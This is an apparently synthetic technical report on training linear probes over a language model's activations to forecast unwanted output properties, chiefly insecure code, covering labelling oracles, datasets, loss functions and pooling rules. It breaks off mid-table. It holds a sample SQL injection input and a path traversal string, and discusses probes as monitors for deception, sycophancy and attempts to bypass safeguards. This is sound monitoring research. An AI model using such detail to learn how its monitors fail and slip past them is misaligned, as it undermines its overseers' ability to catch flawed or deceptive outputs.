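# Predicting from a language model's activations whether its output will have an unwanted property

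## What is predicted, and from what

Activation-based forecasting trains a small classifier on a language model's internal computations to estimate whether the model's output will have a given property. A *run* is one pass of the model from a prompt to a finished output. A *property* is a yes-or-no fact about that output, such as whether the code contains a security flaw, the answer breaks the requested format, or the text falls into an endless loop. Vulnerable code is unusually convenient to study because testing can often show whether the flaw is there.

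### A function that looks up a customer

Suppose a developer asks a model for a Python function that takes a customer's name and fetches the account balance from a database. There are two common ways to write the query:

```python
# joined string: vulnerable
query = "SELECT balance FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)

# parameter: secure
query = "SELECT balance FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
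cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

In the vulnerable version, whatever the user types becomes part of the command. A visitor who enters `x' OR '1'='1` changes the condition to "the name is x, or 1 equals 1", which matches every customer. In the secure version, the question mark is a placeholder for a value, so the database searches for a customer whose name is exactly `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, explains the flaw with a very similar pair of Java queries.

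The flaw is SQL injection, which MITRE's *CWE-89* defines as building a database command from outside input without neutralising the characters that could change the command's meaning. CWE is the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard catalogue of types of software flaw. Another entry, CWE-22, covers path traversal, where a file name such as `../../etc/passwd` lets a program read or write outside the folder it should stay in.

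The two versions of the query are identical up to the equals sign after `name`. A classifier could read the model's activations at the end of the prompt (before the model has written anything), partway through the code, or after the last line. Each time, it would output a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8, estimating the probability that this run ends in vulnerable code. A classifier that reads only the last token positions of the prompt is a *prompt-end probe*.

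Even the best probe that reads a model's activations at the end of the prompt can't tell which runs will be vulnerable if the output varies between runs. Models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a joined string in one run and a parameter in the next. This randomness starts after the prompt, so the activations the probe reads, and therefore its score, are the same in both runs. If three in ten runs from a prompt come out vulnerable, the best possible score is 0.3 for all ten. To study this variation, He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, sampled four answers to each of 500,000 training prompts and trained forecasters to predict the average internal state of the answers and, in some versions, how much it varies. If developers instead set the model to always pick the most likely next word, the output depends almost entirely on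 the prompt, and a confident forecast for a single run is possible in principle.

### What the classifier reads

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector at each token position the *residual stream*. Each layer uses this vector to compute a result and adds that result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the results added so far. Some layers also copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The last token of a prompt is therefore a sensible place to look, because its vector can carry information about the whole request.

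*Activations* are the numbers a model computes at each layer and position. A fairly small model, with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, computes about 13 million residual-stream values for a 100-token prompt.

A *linear probe* typically takes just one of these vectors, from one layer and one position, and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

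Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of learned weights, one per entry of $h$, and $b$ is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, sums the results, adds $b$, and applies the sigmoid function, which maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (0.8, 0.3, -1)$ and $b = 0.2$, the total is $1.6 - 0.3 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 1$, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged.

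One can also translate the vector before classifying it. A single entry of the residual stream seldom means anything to a human reader. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(h)$ is how strongly that entry is active, which is zero for nearly all entries. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and, separately, the use of too many entries at once. Each entry is called a *dictionary feature*, and many respond to a concept a person can recognise. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The reconstruction was inexact, accounting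 for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

One of their features, which responds to security vulnerabilities in code, is close to the customer-lookup case. They found it by fitting a linear classifier to feature activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable snippets. When they forced the feature to five times its normal maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a string and never released the memory. So the feature can push the output towards unsafe code, at least at an unnatural strength. But it also responds to images of people bypassing security measures, and Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features, since representing the concept of lying is different from lying. Similarly, if an "unsafe code" feature is active at the end of a prompt, the model may be about to write flawed code, or the developer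 may only have mentioned security.

A *raw-activation probe* is a classifier that takes the activation vector itself as input, while a *feature-based classifier* takes all the dictionary features. Experiments are needed to determine which predicts better.

### Scores for the classifier

The most common measure is *AUROC* (AUC in some papers), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three vulnerable runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two secure runs score 0.7 and 0.3. The vulnerable run scores higher in four of the six pairs of one vulnerable and one secure run, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

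In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) trained prompt-end probes to predict whether a model's code would both work and be secure. On SQL injection tasks, the average AUROC was 0.780, which means that, given one run that met the standard and one that failed it, a probe would rank them correctly about 78% of the time. That is well above chance but well below what one would want before blocking a developer's request.

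AUROC measures how well the scores rank the runs. Someone who wants to act on the scores has to pick a threshold and flag every run above it, and then recall and precision matter more. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable runs that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged runs that are vulnerable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are vulnerable and the classifier flags 150 runs, 60 of them correctly. Recall is then 60% and precision is 40%.

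Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all runs that have the property. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs were vulnerable, the same classifier at the same threshold would catch about 6 of them and raise about 99 false alarms. Its precision would drop to around 6%, but its AUROC would stay the same.

### Questions that look alike

Researchers have trained probes to answer at least three different questions, and the results all arrive as the same kind of number.

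Some probes predict whether the input is of a certain kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts sent to Google's Gemini models. The label describes the prompt, so it stays the same whether the model helps, refuses or writes nonsense. The customer-lookup request would be labeled harmless, even though the model can still respond to it with vulnerable code.

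Some probes predict whether existing text has the property. *LPASS* (2025) runs finished code through a model and uses probes on the activations to detect vulnerabilities. If the flaw is a string joined with `+ name +`, that text is already in the input, so a probe can succeed by detecting its traces in the activations.

This report is about the forecasting question, which is whether the output of a given run will have the property. Evidence on the other two questions is only partly relevant. Good input probes show that activations contain a lot of information about the request, which helps a little because some requests are riskier than others. Good probes on finished code show that a model represents something related to vulnerability once the flaw is in its context, but it may not represent anything like that twenty tokens earlier.

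Confusing these questions can make an evaluation misleading. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that collapse into repetition and continue until they hit the length limit. A rule that only checks whether a response has reached the limit got an almost perfect AUROC, but it gives no early warning because it fires only once the response has used all its tokens. AUROC also failed to show how much the choice of layer mattered for their probes. On Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a probe's AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of the last 256 tokens before the loop that it flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

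In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to predict the model's behaviour. The system made a prediction only when the probe was confident. On a set of malicious and benign requests, it was confident about whether the model would refuse in about 83% of cases. In the refusal and abstention tests, confident predictions were right more than 90% of the time. Accuracy fell as outputs got longer, and the probes failed when the prediction depended on knowledge the model lacked, such as whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. Both limits matter for code, because a security flaw can appear forty lines into the output and whether it counts as a flaw depends on facts about databases and attackers, whereas a refusal appears early and is the model's own behaviour. The refusal figures should therefore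 not be applied to code.

### From thermometer to alarm

Probes were first used to study networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which measure without disturbing anything. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

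They also asked why deeper layers make better predictions, given that a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the input itself. They explained that the form of the information matters. A photo of a lion and a printout of the file's bytes hold the same content, but a person can recognize the lion only from the photo. The same applies to language models. The prompt and the model's weights already determine everything a prompt-end probe can find out about a run, but the activations put that information in a form that a very simple classifier can use.

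Researchers studying language models soon moved from probing for grammar and sentiment to probing for the quality of the output. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) used probes to look for invented content in a response as the model generated it. Ashok and May instead probed activations from the prompt. By July 2026, *Committed Before Reasoning* treated it as established that a model's activations encode its answer before it writes out its reasoning. Kramár and colleagues' work contributed to probes that Google now runs on live Gemini traffic.

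Success means something different for a probe used as a monitor than for one used to study how a model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, restates the well-known weakness of probes as scientific tools, which is that high accuracy shows the information can be decoded from the activations but not whether the model uses it. For a monitor, a correlation is enough to raise a flag, provided it still holds on prompts unlike the training data. Monitors tend to fail on such prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones.

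### Why forecast what one could inspect

Anyone can read a finished function, test it or run a code scanner over it, so a forecast has to offer more than these checks do.

The clearest advantage of the prediction is that it comes before any flawed code exists, so a system can stop, try again, or add an instruction to use parameters. This matters most when the code is acted on immediately, as when an automated coding agent runs a script as soon as it has written it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for false statements, lists code generation in regulated environments among the few settings where a flag before the first token is useful. In the same study, attempts to correct the output by adjusting the activations failed in all seven models tested.

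A probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. Researchers at Anthropic found that linear probes detected attempts to bypass a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, and Kramár and colleagues' best probes roughly matched prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Both studies compared probes with other language models, but for SQL injection the alternative is often an ordinary code scanner. Scanners also need little computation, so saving computation is a weaker reason to use probes on code than these comparisons suggest.

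Another reason to want a forecast, though the one with the least evidence behind it, is that a probe might catch flaws that inspection misses. Inspection does miss flaws. Sternfeld and colleagues cite a finding that one popular security benchmark's static analyser could reproduce fewer than a third of the benchmark's own vulnerable samples. Reliable security tests exist mostly for benchmark tasks, where someone has written one by hand, and a probe trained on those tasks might flag similar flaws in code that has no test. However, the probe's training labels come from some form of inspection, and if that inspection overlooks a type of flaw, the probe will learn to score runs with that flaw as secure. Simpler signals may also work as well as a probe. In *Detection Without Correction*, the model's confidence in its own output detected errors about as well as the probes, or better, in every model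 above 410 million parameters.

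## How runs get their labels

Training a classifier for the customer-lookup request requires collecting finished runs and labelling each one vulnerable or secure. The test, analyser or judge that assigns the labels is called the *oracle*. The classifier learns to predict the oracle's labels, including the wrong ones.

Suppose the oracle is a rule that flags any database query assembled with a plus sign. Python programmers can also insert a value into a query with an f-string, as in `f"... WHERE name = '{name}'"`. This query is just as open to injection, but the rule marks it secure because it contains no plus sign. A probe trained on these labels would learn to predict plus signs, and it could reach a high AUROC on new runs labelled by the same rule. Random labelling errors mostly make a probe noisier, but a consistent error like this one is worse because the probe can learn it.

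### Static analysers

A static analyser examines source code without running it. Bandit parses a Python program into a syntax tree and checks the tree for risky constructs. Semgrep matches patterns that resemble the code itself. CodeQL loads the code into a database and can trace a value from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. These tools are fast and need no test inputs, so they are the easiest oracle to apply to large numbers of runs.

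Static analysers are also a weak source of labels. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analysers with human review on 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks. The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. CodeQL detected 34% of the vulnerable programs, and a third of its warnings were false. Semgrep detected 54%, and about half of its warnings were false. A probe learns from the individual labels, and only 65% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers'. Comparing only the totals would have hidden this, because Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure and the reviewers classified 61% as secure.

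Rules mislabel code partly because they describe how insecure code is written, and there are many ways to write it. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a CodeQL rule for careless checks on web addresses. The rule matches operations such as `in` and `startswith`. It catches two vulnerable functions, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a secure one.

Flaws that consist of something missing are even harder for analysers to detect. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `sha256(pw)`, which hashes a password without a salt (a random value that makes two identical passwords produce different hashes). The line contains no obviously dangerous operation, and a forgotten permission check leaves no line at all for a rule to match. Among the working programs in the paper's experiments, analysers raised a relevant warning on 15% of the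 insecure ones and 12% of the secure ones, so the warnings barely distinguish the two groups. Analyser labels for the customer lookup may be much more accurate than these averages, because SQL injection involves a visible pattern, the joined string.

The choice of analyser also determines which flaws can appear in the labels. When *PurpCode* (2025) applied two analysers to the same generated code, CodeGuru detected 11 of 25 critical CWEs and CodeQL detected 4.

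Using one analyser for both training and evaluation hides these errors. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used analyser warnings to guide models towards safer code. On one benchmark, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an independent oracle confirmed a significant security gain in only 2. The researchers did not train probes, but the same thing can happen when one analyser labels both a probe's training set and its test set.

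### Tests that run the code

An executable test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result. For the customer lookup, a functional test could pass in an ordinary name and check that the right balance comes back. A security test could pass in `x' OR '1'='1` and check that nothing comes back. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the code uses a placeholder, an escaping routine or a method the tester didn't anticipate.

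CWEval, the benchmark used for Sternfeld and colleagues' probes, has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task has a description of the function to write, a set of functional tests and a set of security tests. It also has reference solutions, including at least one that passes every test and one that works but fails a security test, to show that the flaw is both possible and avoidable. Peng and colleagues chose the security tests to suit the flaw. For code that an attacker could stall, they set a time limit. For memory errors in C, they compile the program with a tool that reports invalid memory access as it runs. For SQL injection, they check what the program did to the data. The task descriptions make clear where untrusted input comes from but never ask for secure code, since many developers wouldn't ask for it either.

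Security has to be scored together with function because code that does nothing is trivially secure. A customer lookup that always returns an empty result passes any injection test. Peng and colleagues found a less obvious case of this with SafeCoder, a method for fine-tuning models to write safer code. Earlier evaluations had tested function and security on separate benchmarks, where the fine-tuned model seemed much more secure and no less functional. On CWEval, which tests the same program for both, fine-tuning cut the share of programs that worked from 31% to 15% and the share that both worked and were secure from 14% to 7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.

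With both tests, a run has four possible outcomes, which a researcher has to reduce to a yes-or-no label. Sternfeld and colleagues required code to be both working and secure, which puts insecure code and broken code under the same label. On the original prompts, 90% of CodeLlama's C programs failed this joint standard, 85% because they didn't work and only 5% because they worked but were insecure. A probe trained on these labels would mostly learn to predict broken code. In Python the mix was better, with 36% working but insecure and 24% broken. For a security monitor, it is cleaner to drop the broken programs and compare working insecure code with working secure code. This discards data, but ordinary tests already catch much of the broken code.

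Current models still write plenty of working but insecure code that can be used to train a predictor. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran CWEval on 32 models with 100 samples per task. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Tests can also mislabel runs. Passing a test shows only that the code withstood the attacks included in it. A test can also require something the prompt doesn't state. In 98% of Rahman and colleagues' tasks for CWE-770 (allocating resources without a limit), the tests check for a limit the prompt doesn't mention. CWEval has only one or two tasks for several CWEs, so a label that seems to cover a type of flaw may cover only one function.

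### Human reviewers and language models as judges

A human reviewer can find a flaw that nobody has written a rule or a test for. Firouzi and Ghafari had one reviewer read all 1,080 programs and another read 108 of them, and the two agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the reviewers checked each program only for its one target CWE, so a program they marked secure could still contain a different flaw.

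Review gets much harder when the function comes from a larger program. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from existing datasets and found none that a reader could show to be vulnerable from the function alone. Of 90 functions labeled "secure", 82 could be made vulnerable by inventing surrounding code. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a real function that reads the next character from a buffer without checking for the buffer's end. A type definition and a caller elsewhere in the program show that this is a flaw. The joined query in the customer lookup is ambiguous in the same way, since it is harmless if `name` can only come from a fixed list of safe names.

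A language model can do the reviewing at far lower cost, and it can cover flaws that an analyser has no rule for. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used GPT-4o because CodeQL covered only some of the target CWEs. Label quality depends heavily on the judge and on what it reads. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, asked code models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama families whether functions were vulnerable, and most did no better than guessing. Newer models still miss many flaws. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 21% of the insecure programs at a false-alarm rate of 12%, against 18% for static analysers. Some of that shortfall comes from tests with unstated requirements, which no judge could infer from the code. Labels are more accurate when the evidence includes a developer's fix. *CleanVul* (2024)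 used a language model to pick out security fixes from GitHub commits and reports that 90.6% of its labels are correct.

How safe the code sounds may also influence a judge's verdict. Rahman and colleagues delete all comments before their auditing model scores a program, because the model could mistake a comment such as "prevent path traversal" for evidence that the code does so. If such comments mislead a judge, a probe trained on its labels may learn to predict reassuring comments. Researchers should at least compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones, as Lunghi and colleagues did.

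### Vulnerable functions and their repairs

The other main source of labels is the history of public software projects, which requires no runs. When a developer fixes a security flaw, the history keeps the function as it was before and after the fix, so a researcher can label the old version vulnerable and the new one secure.

Doing this automatically produces large datasets with poor labels. A commit that fixes a flaw often changes other code too, and the usual procedure marks every function it touched as vulnerable. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in the widely used Devign dataset and judged 24% of the labels correct. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) reported 80% for the same dataset. Much of the gap probably comes from different standards for a correct label. Ding and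 colleagues required the function itself to contain a vulnerability, while the 80% figure counts code that is merely relevant to the reported vulnerability.

SVEN is a smaller and much cleaner collection. He and Vechev (*Large Language Models for Code*, 2023) assembled it to train a method that steers models towards secure or insecure code. They started from three existing collections of GitHub commits and inspected the candidates by hand. For example, they removed a commit that had been labelled a path-traversal fix because its message contained "path" and "fix", though it only changed a directory name. They also removed unrelated tidying-up and repairs that made sense only within one project.

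They ended up with 803 pairs, or 1,606 functions, covering nine CWEs. SQL injection is the largest group, with 408 Python functions averaging 18 lines. Command injection has 212 functions, path traversal 114 and cross-site scripting 100. The remaining five groups are memory and arithmetic errors in C and C++, in functions that average more than 100 lines. Ding and colleagues checked a sample of SVEN's vulnerable functions and found that 94% of the labels were correct.

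Pairs like these are useful for training probes because the two versions share a topic and most of their text, so a probe can't distinguish them just from what the function is for. Yu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on SVEN functions for each CWE.

But SVEN labels code, not runs. Its functions come from GitHub projects, and the monitored model only reads them. If someone wrote a request for each pair and placed either version after it, the activations would be identical until the first token where the versions differ, but the labels would be opposite. A probe at the end of the prompt therefore can't learn anything from the contrast, even if the labels are accurate.

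The flaws in SVEN may also differ from those current models produce. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest flagship models from three companies often treat a user's search text as a regular expression, which lets an attacker stall the program. Earlier models had used a plain text search. The flaw falls under CWE-400, which isn't one of the nine categories SVEN covers.

### When one prompt gives different outcomes

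*On-policy data* comes from the monitored model's own runs. A researcher gives the model a prompt, saves the activations, lets it finish, and applies the oracle to the output. Because random sampling can give one prompt both labels, the target for a prompt-end probe becomes a probability, which the researcher estimates from $K$ runs:

$$s = \frac{\text{number of runs with the property}}{K}$$

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) made such estimates for success at mathematics and coding problems. It used 50 runs per prompt for small Qwen models but 5 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, because its runs take more compute.

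The standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true rate, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, where $p$ is the true rate and $K$ is the number of runs. For a prompt whose code is vulnerable 30% of the time, the standard error is about 0.20 with 5 runs and 0.06 with 50. With 5 runs, there is a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) that all of them produce secure code, which would give the prompt the same label as one that never produces vulnerable code.

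Researchers often reduce repeated runs to a single yes-or-no label, and the rule they choose changes what the label means. If a prompt has a 30% chance of producing vulnerable code on each run, the chance that most of five runs are vulnerable is 16%, while the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 83%. Lugoloobi and colleagues counted a problem as solved in their coding experiments if any of five attempts succeeded. That is reasonable for someone who can check the answers and keep a correct one. The same rule applied to security would mark a prompt safe even if four of its five runs produced vulnerable code.

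Researchers can avoid repeated runs by having the model always pick the most likely next word. When Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs per prompt this way, the verdicts differed in only 2 of 324 cases. The labels then describe the model under that setting, which developers may not use. Sternfeld and colleagues also ran an experiment with random sampling, generating ten programs per prompt.

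Even with random sampling, whether code is secure seems to depend more on the task than on chance. Rahman and colleagues found that for 86% of insecure working programs, all the other programs by the same model for the same task and sampling setting were also insecure. For most models they drew only three programs per setting, so this doesn't show that the flaw was certain. They also found that the task explained 57% of the variation in whether working code was insecure, while the model that wrote it explained 6%. The task's influence makes insecurity easier to forecast from the prompt, but it also lets weak probes score well. The CWE that a task targets predicts insecurity with an AUROC of 0.77 by itself, so a probe could match that score just by recognising the kind of task. Showing that a probe detects more than this requires labels that vary among prompts of the same kind.

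### Choosing a source

The remaining option is to use synthetic text. A researcher can write templates for a vulnerable function and a secure one, then fill in different names, or use a ready-made collection such as the Juliet test suite. The labels are correct by design, but Ding and colleagues note that synthetic sets miss much of the complexity of real vulnerabilities.

| Source | Cost | Label quality | Closeness to the deployed model |
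|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy runs | Cheap to generate; expensive to write tests for | As good as the oracle | High, if prompts and sampling settings match real use |
| Repaired-code pairs | Free to reuse; slow to check by hand | High in SVEN, often poor in automatic collections | Low, because other people wrote the code |
| Synthetic or template text | Very low | High for the flaw in the template | Lowest, because the code is artificial and repetitive |

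Tests are usually the main bottleneck in collecting on-policy data. Santos de Moura and colleagues evaluated 380,800 programs and spent no more than $600 on commercial models, but all those programs answer the same 119 tasks. Borrowed pairs avoid this bottleneck and are a sensible way to train a detector for code that already exists. For a forecast, at least the test set should consist of the monitored model's own runs, because no other source shows how often that model makes the mistake.

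On-policy labels also go out of date when the model changes. For example, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weakness types they compared. Labels from the older model's runs would have understated the newer model's risk.

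## Building and fitting the classifier

Once every run has a label, fitting a probe is the quick part, because nearly all the computation goes into running the language model. For a set of coding requests like the customer lookup, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on each prompt, let it finish, and have the oracle label the output. Set some prompts aside for validation and others for the final test, keeping related prompts together.
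2. Store the activations at the layers and token positions of interest. For a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the last prompt token alone takes about 260 megabytes per thousand runs. Every token of a 100-token prompt takes a hundred times as much.
3. Pool the positions, if there are several, so that each run has one vector or one score.
4. Standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
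5. Fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on the training runs.
6. Repeat the fit for each combination of layer, pooling rule and penalty strength, and keep the combination that scores best on the validation runs.
7. Test that classifier once, on runs that played no part in the earlier choices.

Wu and Wei (2026) use a typical single-token probe in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. For most models, they tried 40 candidates, combining five depths with eight penalty strengths. Chat models put markers around every message, and the "last token of the prompt" in their set-up is the token just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, not a word from the request. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tuned which of these tokens at the end of the prompt to use.

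The means and standard deviations in step 4, and anything else computed to prepare the data, have to come from the training runs only. Otherwise, information about the test runs leaks into the fit. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted whether a small Qwen model's code would pass its unit tests. Before fitting, Di Cicco projected the activations onto the directions that hold 95% of their variance, and recomputed those directions for each training set.

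### The loss and its penalty

Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise a loss. For $n$ training runs, with $y_i = 1$ if run $i$ is vulnerable and 0 if it is secure, the regularised logistic loss is

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda R(w)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe's probability for run $i$. If the probe gives 0.8 to a vulnerable run, that run adds $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ to the sum. If the run is secure, the same 0.8 adds $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

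The last term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A probe needs this penalty because there are usually more weights than training runs. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred runs, a linear probe can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Without a penalty, the fit could then keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger.

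The two common penalties are

$$R_{L2}(w) = \sum_j w_j^2, \qquad R_{L1}(w) = \sum_j |w_j|$$

L2 regularization pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so large weights shrink a lot, small ones hardly move, and almost none reach exactly zero. L1 regularization pulls equally hard on weights of any size, so a weight ends up at exactly zero if it doesn't reduce the prediction error enough to outweigh the penalty.

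L1 and L2 penalties have different effects when two inputs carry the same information. If two entries of the vector are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them, the L2 penalty is 2 for the split (1, 1) and 4 for the split (2, 0), so the fit divides the weight evenly. The L1 penalty is 2 for both splits, so it doesn't favor keeping both entries. L2 is the usual choice for raw activations, where information is spread over many entries. L1 is more attractive for dictionary features because it leaves a short list of features that a person can read.

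Researchers usually leave $b$ out of the penalty, as Wu and Wei did, since it only sets the overall level of the scores. They choose $\lambda$ using validation data. Probes on code seem to need a strong penalty. Di Cicco tried five strengths, and the combination of settings that most often worked best used the strongest. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes to separate vulnerable Python functions from their repairs, and the strongest of three penalties worked best for all five models. When the best penalty is the strongest one tried, an even stronger one might have done better.

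### A simpler classifier and a more complex one

The simplest alternative needs no loss at all. Average the activations of the vulnerable runs, average those of the secure runs, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\mathrm{vulnerable}} - \mu_{\mathrm{secure}}$$

The *difference-of-means* direction $w$ is the average activation vector of runs with the property minus the average of runs without it. A new run with activation vector $h$ has the score $w \cdot h$, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages. This method has no regularization penalty to tune. If the data consist of matched pairs, whatever the two members of each pair share cancels out in the subtraction.

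Difference of means ignores how much each entry varies within a class. Suppose two entries both differ by 1 on average between vulnerable and secure runs, but one barely varies otherwise and the other swings by 10 from run to run. Difference of means gives them equal weight, so the noisy entry obscures the useful one. Standardising the entries mostly fixes this case, but it doesn't help with noise that several entries share. Logistic regression can learn weights that cancel shared noise.

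Neither logistic regression nor difference of means is always better. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared them on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using test data unlike the training set. Logistic regression gave the best probe for deception (AUROC 0.72) and for high-stakes situations (0.77). Difference of means gave the best probe for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false claim (0.88). Among deception probes that read only the last token, difference of means scored 0.70 and logistic regression 0.57. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers using difference of means, which slightly favours that method. Difference of means takes so little compute that anyone fitting a probe should probably run it as a baseline.

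At the other end is a small neural network, which puts one or more layers of its own between the activations and the score:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(v \cdot \max(0,\, Ah + c) + b\big)$$

Here $A$, $c$, $v$ and $b$ are learned, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Such a network can represent combinations that a weighted sum can't. Suppose code is vulnerable when it escapes the user's input for one database but sends the query to another. With two escaping routines and two databases, no choice of two weights and a constant gets all four cases right, because the vulnerability depends on whether the routine matches the database. However, the language model's layers may already have computed the mismatch and stored it as a direction in the residual stream, in which case a linear probe is enough.

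A linear probe usually seems to do about as well as a small neural network. Wu and Wei trained probes on up to a million labelled factual statements, and replacing the linear probe with a network of 256 hidden units lowered the average AUROC by 0.001. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the linear probe did better on coding problems in all six model settings, once by 0.91 to 0.56. The network helped mainly on mathematics when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length before answering, where it raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76. So a network is worth trying when the linear probe does poorly and there are plenty of labels.

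A network's result also depends on its random starting weights. Penalised logistic regression avoids this because its loss has a single minimum, so every fit reaches the same solution. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, but this helped much less than changing the probe's design did.

### Pooling several tokens into one score

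A prompt-end probe that reads one token needs no pooling. A classifier that reads a whole prompt, or the code written so far, has one vector per token and has to produce one score per run. Let $h_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$, $T$ the number of tokens, and $s_t = w \cdot h_t$ the score of a single token before adding the constant. The common rules are:

| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
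| Last token | $s_T$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Maximum of each entry | $\sum_j w_j \max_t h_{t,j}$ |
| Maximum token score | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Maximum over sliding windows of $k$ tokens | $\max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} s_{t+i}$ |
| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t = e^{s_t/\phi} / \sum_u e^{s_u/\phi}$ |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}$ |

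In each case the probability is the sigmoid of the pooled score plus $b$. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives most of these formulas and compares the rules on a different monitoring task. The softmax rule is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. A large temperature $\phi$ weights all tokens almost equally, and a small one puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. The attention rule learns a separate vector $q$ that sets each token's weight, so a token can have a large weight even if its score is low.

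Suppose a classifier takes two dictionary features as input over three tokens of the customer lookup. The first feature responds to joined strings and has weight 1.5, and the second responds to placeholders and has weight −1.0. The constant is −1.5, and the feature values at the three tokens are (0, 1.2), (2.0, 0) and (0.1, 0.3).

| Rule | Pooled features | Total | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
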